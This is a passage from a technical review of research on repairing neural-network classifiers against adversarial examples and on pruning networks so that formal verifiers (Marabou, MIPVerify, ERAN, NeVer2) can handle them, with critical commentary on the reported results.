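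On MNIST, they repaired the hybrid using a single adversarial image. The repaired model correctly classified at least 20 per cent of the adversarial images, all of which had fooled the unrepaired hybrid. On CIFAR10, the improvement was not substantial, which the group attributed to the greater complexity of the dataset and the model.

The attack also succeeded when the group ran it on the repaired hybrids. The progress report concludes that the models had become resistant to adversarial examples made for the old model, but not to the attack in general. The original networks remained more robust to this attack than the repaired hybrids.

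It is also unclear how much of the 20 per cent came from the repair itself. The repaired and unrepaired hybrids each resisted some of the adversarial images made for the other. The group suggested that there may be different categories of adversarial example and called for further investigation. A simpler explanation is that the attack tailors each image to one set of weights, so almost any change to the weights makes some of the images ineffective. A control with random weight changes of the same size would have distinguished between the two explanations, but neither paper includes one.

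### What a guarantee would need

Guidotti and Leofante define repair as adjusting a network so as to formally guarantee correct responses under adversarial perturbation, but their method gives no such guarantee. The slack allows even the chosen image to stay misclassified. The constraints cover only chosen images, not the endless slight variations of each, and no verifier checks the repaired model. Guidotti and Leofante acknowledge that the procedure is not general enough to protect against perturbations it did not include. They add that this might matter less against real-world adversaries than against artificial ones, and leave the question to further work.

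As with the hand controller, a safety margin would have given a modest guarantee. If the correct class leads by *m* and the difference between any two scores changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance *m*/*L*. *WARP* (2026), a repair method for language models, enforces such a margin and derives a safe radius around each repaired internal representation. For a hybrid network, *L* is easy to compute from the SVM's weights. But the radius would apply to features, and converting it to a distance in pixels requires a bound on how much the convolutional layers amplify small changes.

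### Later methods that cover whole neighbourhoods

Two years later, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to repair a network on infinitely many inputs by repairing it at finitely many points. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. Their method changes only parameters that leave the region boundaries in place. The regions cut any flat-sided set of inputs into pieces, and a linear requirement then holds throughout the set if it holds at the corners of every piece. The drawback is that there can be too many corners to check, since a box in *n* dimensions has 2ⁿ of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, report that the best method of this kind needed more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for one region in 16 dimensions, whereas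 an MNIST image has 784 pixels, each of which is a dimension.

PatchPro, presented by Chi, Ma and colleagues in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), avoids corners. It leaves the original network N unchanged and adds a small network Pᵢ, called a patch, for each image xᵢ. A switch turns the patch on when every pixel of an input x is within *r* of the corresponding pixel of xᵢ, and the output is then N(x) + Pᵢ(x).

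A verifier called DeepPoly guides the training. It places linear bounds on each neuron's output and uses them to compute, for the whole neighbourhood at once, an upper limit on how far each wrong class's score can exceed the right one's. The training loss is the sum of the limits that are above zero. When the loss reaches zero, DeepPoly has proved that every image in the neighbourhood gets the right label. If training does not bring the loss to zero, PatchPro splits the neighbourhood in two and bounds each half separately, which makes the bounds tighter.

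On three MNIST networks, with 50 to 1,000 images and *r* up to 0.3, every repair succeeded without reducing test accuracy and took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. DeepPoly becomes slow and imprecise on deep networks, so for CIFAR10 and the larger Tiny ImageNet, Chi and colleagues moved the repair into feature space, as Tacchella's group had done. They trained each patch on a box around the features of sampled adversarial images. They state that this repair has no provable guarantee, because other images in the neighbourhood may have features outside the box. When they presented PatchPro in May 2025, they nonetheless claimed in the abstract provable repair in 100 per cent of cases on multiple high-dimensional datasets.

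The same experiments are relevant to the 2019 approach. On CIFAR10, two earlier methods that solve linear programs for selected layers corrected the classification of every adversarial image they received. But AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, then found a new adversarial image near each of these images. One of the two methods also lost as much as 82 percentage points of test accuracy. PatchPro lost no test accuracy, and AutoAttack found no adversarial images near the repaired images.

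PatchPro's success is less impressive than it looks from these figures. A switch that detects every input near xᵢ could simply return the stored label of xᵢ, which would satisfy the property without any patch. Performance on other images is therefore a better test. For these, PatchPro turns on the patches trained for whatever class the original network assigns to the clean image, and keeps them on while an attacker alters the image. On CIFAR10, 93.4 per cent of test images withstood AutoAttack for one network and 88.3 per cent for the other, exactly the networks' accuracies on clean images. This suggests that the patches mostly push the output towards the class chosen beforehand. A deployed system might see only the altered image and would first have to recover the clean image's class, for which Chi and colleagues propose a separate detection method.

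ProRepair, the 2025 method of Ma and colleagues, reverses the 2019 design by changing the early layers and keeping the final ones. It first finds a small box of feature values, close to those of the misclassified image, where a verifier proves that the final layers give the right answer. It then trains the early layers until the image's features fall inside that box. To repair a whole region of inputs, it looks for the input that most violates the property, repairs the model on that input, and checks the region with the verifier. If the proof fails, it splits the region. It returns a model only once the proof covers every piece.

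ProRepair fixed all 36 faulty cases in a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while the best earlier method fixed 8. It can also handle regions with 18 times as many dimensions as the earlier limit of 16. That is still under 300 input values, so a guarantee for every pixel of even an MNIST image appears to be out of its range. Ma and colleagues also report a case study that casts doubt on last-layer repair. On images with a planted trigger, changing the final layers reduced accuracy by nearly 40 per cent, while changing the early layers reduced it by 1.5 per cent.

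The method most similar to the 2019 one is ProF, which Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) presented in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*. It repairs classifiers whose decision about a person changes with attributes such as gender or age. Like the hybrid repair, it uses a solver to change the last layer. The 2019 constraints contain the features of one image, whereas ProF computes bounds that enclose the features of every input in a set and requires the same decision for all of them, whether or not that decision is correct. It first trains the early layers to tighten these bounds. ProF removed about 96 per cent of the unfairness measured on full datasets, compared with 71 per cent for the best competitor.

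Bounds of this kind would also work in the hybrid network, with the right label as the requirement. Suppose each feature xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ for every image in a neighbourhood, and let vⱼ be the right class's weight for that feature minus a rival's. Apart from the biases, the right class's smallest possible lead over the rival is

Σⱼ (max(vⱼ, 0) lⱼ + min(vⱼ, 0) uⱼ).

Requiring this lead, biases included, to stay positive for every rival still gives a linear program, and its solution would protect the whole neighbourhood. However, bounds tight enough for a solution to exist are hard to compute through six convolutional layers. Network size thus limits guaranteed repair as much as it limits verification, and in 2020 the group turned to making networks smaller.

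## Pruning networks so that verifiers can handle them, 2020 onwards

Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether pruning image classifiers would let verifiers built by other groups handle them. The classifiers were small, with roughly 53,000 or 111,000 weights, but the verifiers almost never finished within ten minutes on the unpruned networks. The plan was to prune during training, then verify and deploy the smaller network.

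### Two ways to prune

Weight pruning starts from a normally trained network. It sorts the weights by size, sets the smallest ones to zero up to a chosen fraction, and retrains the network to recover lost accuracy. It removes a neuron only if it removes all of that neuron's connections.

Neuron pruning removes whole neurons. Guidotti and colleagues adapted it from network slimming, a technique for convolutional networks. It relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's total *z* before the activation function:

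BN(z) = γ (z − μ)/√(v + e) + β.

Here μ and *v* are the mean and variance of *z* estimated during training, *e* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. If γ is zero, the neuron outputs max(0, β) for all inputs, so it carries no information about them. The method has three steps.

1. Train the network with an extra penalty, λ times the sum of all |γ|, which pushes many of the scales towards zero.
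2. Sort the scales from all hidden layers together and remove the chosen fraction of neurons with the smallest ones, along with their connections.
3. Train the remaining network again.

Some verifiers don't accept batch normalisation, so the group merged each batch normalisation layer into the linear layer before it. If a neuron has weights *W* and bias *b*, the merged neuron has weights γW/√(v + e) and bias γ(b − μ)/√(v + e) + β. Merging doesn't change the network's outputs, apart from rounding. Suppose a neuron has one input, weight 2 and bias 1, with μ = 3, v = 4, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ignoring *e*. The factor γ/√v is 0.25, so the new weight is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the new bias is 0.25 × (1 − 3) + 0.1 = −0.4. For an input of 4, the original neuron computes 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, which batch normalisation turns into 0.25 × (9 − 3) + 0.1 = 1.6. The merged neuron computes 0.5 × 4 − 0.4 = 1.6 in one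 step.

### The experiment

The group trained networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows articles of clothing and is harder to classify. Each network had three hidden ReLU layers, with 64, 32 and 16 neurons in the smaller design and 128, 64 and 32 in the larger one. The property was that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 never changes the label. Three complete verifiers had 600 seconds for each search:

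- Marabou, an SMT solver built for neural networks;
- MIPVerify, which turns the whole question into a MILP and looks for the closest adversarial example;
- ERAN, which first computes an over-approximation of the outputs and then calls a MILP solver to look for a concrete adversarial example.

For each design, the group chose 20 images on which a quick gradient attack had either succeeded against every version of the network or failed against every version. MIPVerify and ERAN searched for any wrong label. Marabou had no easy way to express that, so the group ran 19 searches with it, each for one particular wrong label. Its counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two.

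The table shows the MNIST results. "Robustness" is the networks' score against the gradient attack, and an asterisk marks cells in which some runs failed numerically.

| MNIST network | Accuracy | Robustness | Marabou (of 19) | MIPVerify (of 20) | ERAN (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, unpruned | 0.982 | 0.322 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% of neurons removed | 0.982 | 0.264 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| 50% of neurons removed | 0.975 | 0.204 | 5 | 15 | 17 |
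| 75% of neurons removed | 0.951 | 0.170 | 18 | 16* | 20 |
| Strongest penalty, nothing removed | 0.961 | 0.200 | 0* | 15* | 20 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.982 | 0.346 | 8 | 5* | 14 |
| Larger, unpruned | 0.985 | 0.360 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% of neurons removed | 0.984 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 80% of neurons removed | 0.963 | 0.151 | 18 | 14* | 19 |
| Strongest penalty, nothing removed | 0.963 | 0.151 | 0* | 17* | 20 |
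| 90% of weights removed | 0.985 | 0.405 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With strong neuron pruning, the verifiers went from solving no searches on the smaller network to solving nearly all of them. Moderate pruning also helped that network but did almost nothing for the larger one, which still had 111 hidden neurons after losing half. The smaller network had about that many before pruning, when no verifier could handle it. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar. After the strongest neuron pruning, Marabou, MIPVerify and ERAN solved 19, 20 and 20 searches on the smaller network and 0, 17 and 20 on the larger one.

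### Why removing neurons helps more

A ReLU neuron forces a complete verifier to consider two cases if its total *z* can be negative or positive. Suppose *z* lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A standard MILP encoding describes the output *y* with a variable *a* that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When *a* = 0, *y* must be 0, and when *a* = 1, *y* must equal *z*. With *k* such neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of *a* values, though solvers rule out most of them without trying each one. Removing a neuron removes its *a*, while setting a weight to zero only shortens the sum that defines *z*.

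The network sizes support this explanation. After the strongest pruning, the smaller design had 27 hidden neurons and 9,624 weights if the group had removed neurons, but all 112 hidden neurons and 5,290 weights if it had removed weights. Every verifier solved more searches on the neuron-pruned version, although it had almost twice as many weights. Across both datasets, both designs, all three pruning strengths and all three verifiers, neuron pruning did better in 22 of 36 comparisons and weight pruning in one. In the other 13, the verifiers solved no searches on either version.

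Guidotti and colleagues also timed a version of ERAN that computes only the over-approximation. This version never splits into cases, so its speed should depend on the number of weights. On MNIST, weight-pruned networks were faster to analyse in all six comparisons, for example taking 0.23 seconds against 0.40 for the smaller design at the strongest setting. But on Fashion-MNIST they were faster in only two of six, so this test supports the explanation less well than the paper suggests.

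ERAN solved all 20 searches on each of the networks trained with the strongest penalty but not pruned. The reason can be found in the solver's log files, where MIPVerify's problems for these networks had less than a quarter as many whole-number variables as those for the weight-pruned networks, probably because the software had dropped neurons whose connections were all zero. On the larger MNIST network, removing 80 per cent of the neurons left accuracy and robustness the same to three decimals, so those neurons probably had no effect. With a weak penalty, removing neurons did help. On the smaller MNIST network, ERAN solved one search with the middle setting's penalty alone and 17 after half the neurons were also removed.

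So the number of neurons that can still switch between their two cases seems to be what matters, and a strong penalty can reduce that number without any pruning. The strongest pruning setting also used a penalty 1,000 times larger than the middle one, so its better results come from both changes together.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that applies the same idea in reverse. Its designers take a network and build another that computes exactly the same function but has more neurons that can switch, which makes the same property harder to verify.

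### Proofs, counterexamples and failed runs

In the setting with the best verification results, the smaller MNIST network's accuracy fell from 0.982 to 0.951, and its robustness fell by almost half, from 0.322 to 0.170. Most of the loss came with the penalty, which on its own reduced accuracy to 0.961 and robustness to 0.200. These results are hard to reconcile with Guidotti and colleagues' statement that accuracy and robustness did not differ substantially from those of the unpruned networks. The group suggested that retraining for robustness might help. Pruning 90 per cent of the weights preserved accuracy and slightly raised robustness on MNIST, but it helped the verifiers much less.

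A solved search can end with either a proof of safety or an adversarial example, and the paper doesn't separate the two outcomes. The attack had already found adversarial examples for some of the images. The group's selection method also excluded every image on which pruning changed the attack's outcome. The counts therefore measure how often verifiers finish and can't show whether the pruned networks are safer.

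MIPVerify sometimes returned values that were not numbers, and its developers confirmed that the underlying solver had trouble with the ill-conditioned matrices that pruning produced. Marabou sometimes immediately answered "unsatisfiable", which normally means that no adversarial example exists. That answer would have been wrong for any image with a known adversarial example of the class in question. The group cautiously counted all these failed runs as timeouts.

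Even a correct proof covers only the pruned network. In a 2021 summary of this research, Guidotti acknowledged that he had not defined a formal connection between the pruned network and the original, because he assumed that people would deploy the pruned one. That assumption is reasonable for a new system, but it doesn't help someone who needs a guarantee for a network already in use. Guidotti proposed treating pruning as a form of abstraction, so that a proof about the pruned network would also hold for the original. Ordinary pruning doesn't allow this, because it doesn't ensure that the pruned network's outputs include all those of the original.

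### NeVer 2.0, pyNeVer and NeVer2

The group put its pruning methods into NeVer 2.0, the 2020 successor to the original NeVer. Guidotti and colleagues describe an early prototype that loads or trains a network, prunes it by either method and passes it to Marabou, ERAN or MIPVerify. The prototype had no verification algorithm of its own, and their paper repeats the earlier pruning results.

That changed with pyNeVer in 2021, a software library on which the group built a tool called NeVer2. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, explain its algorithm, which tracks whole sets of values through the network. It stores each set as a star,

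{c + Vx : Cx ≤ d},

which consists of a centre *c*, directions *V*, and linear constraints on how far one may move along them. A linear layer just transforms *c* and *V*. At each ReLU neuron, two linear programs give the lowest and highest value, *l* and *u*, that its total can take. If both have the same sign, the neuron is linear over the whole star. Otherwise NeVer2 has two options. It can split the star in two, which is exact but may double the number of stars at every neuron. Or it can keep one star and allow every output in the triangle

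y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For l = −1 and u = 3, this allows *y* to reach 0.75 at *z* = 0, where the true output is 0. The triangle is safe to use but can produce spurious counterexamples. A mixed mode splits only at the neurons with the largest triangles and uses triangles for the rest. The original NeVer refined its abstraction equally everywhere.

In 2022, Demarchi and Guidotti tried to find a better way to choose which neurons to split. Their method first runs the coarse analysis, and if this fails to prove the property, it picks an output that seems to violate the property and searches for an input that produces something close to that output. If that input is a real counterexample, the network is unsafe. If not, the method estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output at that input, combines these estimates with the triangle sizes to select neurons to split, and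 runs the analysis once more.

They tested the new method on nine cases from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The property was true in every case, and each method could split six neurons. The mixed mode proved all nine cases, in 6 to 15 seconds each. The two versions of the new method took about as long, 7 to 17 seconds, but proved the property in only 58 and 55 of 90 attempts, ten per case. Demarchi and Guidotti attribute this to when the neurons are chosen. The new method ranks them all in advance, whereas the mixed mode chooses in each layer after refining the earlier ones, so its choices reflect where the analysis is still coarse.

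Repair made less progress in these tools. The NeVer 2.0 paper states that the prototype could retrain on counterexamples, as the original did, but reports no test of this and lists closer integration of verification and learning as future work. The 2021 summary still listed repair among the features planned for the complete version. Guidotti (2022), in *Verification of Neural Networks for Safety and Security-critical Domains*, describes pyNeVer as a tool for training, pruning and verification, and mentions that the group would like to use failed verification to improve a controller's training. None of these descriptions includes the solver-based repairs of 2019, so the evidence supports only a basic retraining loop in the prototype.

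### Pruning guided by a verifier

Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, provide the missing link between a pruned network and its original by removing a neuron only when they can prove that this does no harm. For instance, if a ReLU neuron's weighted sum never changes sign, the neuron is linear and can be merged into the next layer without changing any output. They first use MILP to bound each neuron's sum, then run random inputs to rule out neurons whose sum changes sign, and finally use Marabou to check the rest.

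The guarantee limits how many neurons one can remove. In the 45 ACAS Xu networks, only 4.2 per cent were removable over the whole input range. Allowing small errors helped little. A straight line can replace a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, for example, with an error of at most 0.375, but such errors add up through the network. A tolerance that raised the share to 4.9 per cent gave an error bound of 525 on the output, which is useless, although Lahav and Katz note that their bounds are far from tight.

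They had much more success after dividing the input range into 32,768 small boxes and simplifying a separate copy of the network for each. In a sample of 50 boxes, they could remove 82.5 per cent of the neurons on average: 70.2 per cent of the network's neurons were linear within the box, and they could remove another 12.3 per cent without changing which output was selected. The drawbacks are that the method produces thousands of networks and that dividing the range this way works only with few inputs. ACAS Xu has five, far fewer than even a small image.

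ACAS Xu networks were already compact, so these figures don't transfer directly to the 2020 classifiers. But they make it unlikely that one could remove three-quarters of a normally trained network's neurons and keep the same function everywhere. The method also needs a verifier to shrink a network that may be too large for verifiers. The MILP bounds partly avoid this problem, since they accounted for most of the removable neurons with a limit of ten seconds per query.

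### Pruning ratios and verified robustness

*Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (Le and Cao, January 2026) cites the 2020 study as evidence that pruning can improve verifiable robustness, though that study showed only that verifiers finish more often. Le and Cao come closer to measuring verifiable robustness by counting proved properties. They trained ten small convolutional networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then removed 10 to 80 per cent of the convolutional weights and retrained every network to the same minimum accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN had five minutes for each of 100 images per network.

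| Average number of images proved robust | Unpruned | 40% pruned | 70% pruned | 80% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixel change up to 0.007 | 54.3 | 59.7 | 33.6 | 16.6 |
| Mars frost, up to 0.0003 | 77.3 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| Mars frost, up to 0.0009 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 39.1 | 37.9 |

Le and Cao conclude that the best ratio is 40 to 50 per cent for MNIST and 70 to 80 per cent for the Mars images. Heavy pruning clearly does harm on MNIST, but the gains are uncertain. The MNIST counts had a standard deviation between networks of 27 to 29 at 0 and 40 per cent pruning, so with ten networks an average gain of five images could easily be chance. The gain on the Mars images is more consistent at small pixel changes and disappears at larger ones. Le and Cao also pruned weights, which the 2020 results suggest helps a complete verifier less than pruning neurons. A comparable study of neuron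 pruning, with accuracy held constant and proofs counted separately, would better test the group's idea.

### The scale of current verifiers

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2020. The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The table gives the best result by any tool on three of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues report.

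| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Searches solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 139 | 47 |
| CORA (MNIST and two other image sets) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 152 of 180 | 25 | 127 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 127 | 33 |

The CORA networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, over 15 times as many neurons as the smaller 2020 design, and the time limit averaged 30 seconds. Today's verifiers could therefore probably settle many of the 2020 searches without pruning, although the difficulty also depends on the size of the pixel changes and on how the network was trained. Most of the solved CORA searches ended in counterexamples, so here too proofs should be counted separately. The CIFAR-100 result partly understates what the tools can do, because the benchmark's organisers had removed the images that a simple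 method could already verify.

None of the competition's 13 entrants was a NeVer tool. The group contributed VNN-LIB, the common format for stating properties, which Demarchi, Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella described in 2023. Other researchers released a stricter second version in 2026.

Networks used in practice can still be too large to verify. In 2022, Guidotti wanted to verify an object detector for a car's electronic rear-view mirror. The preferred design, YOLO, had 109 convolutional layers, while the benchmarks of the 2021 verification competition had at most 11. Guidotti proposed pruning as one way to reduce this difference. The 2026 competition includes a YOLO benchmark, but the benchmark's designers first replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.
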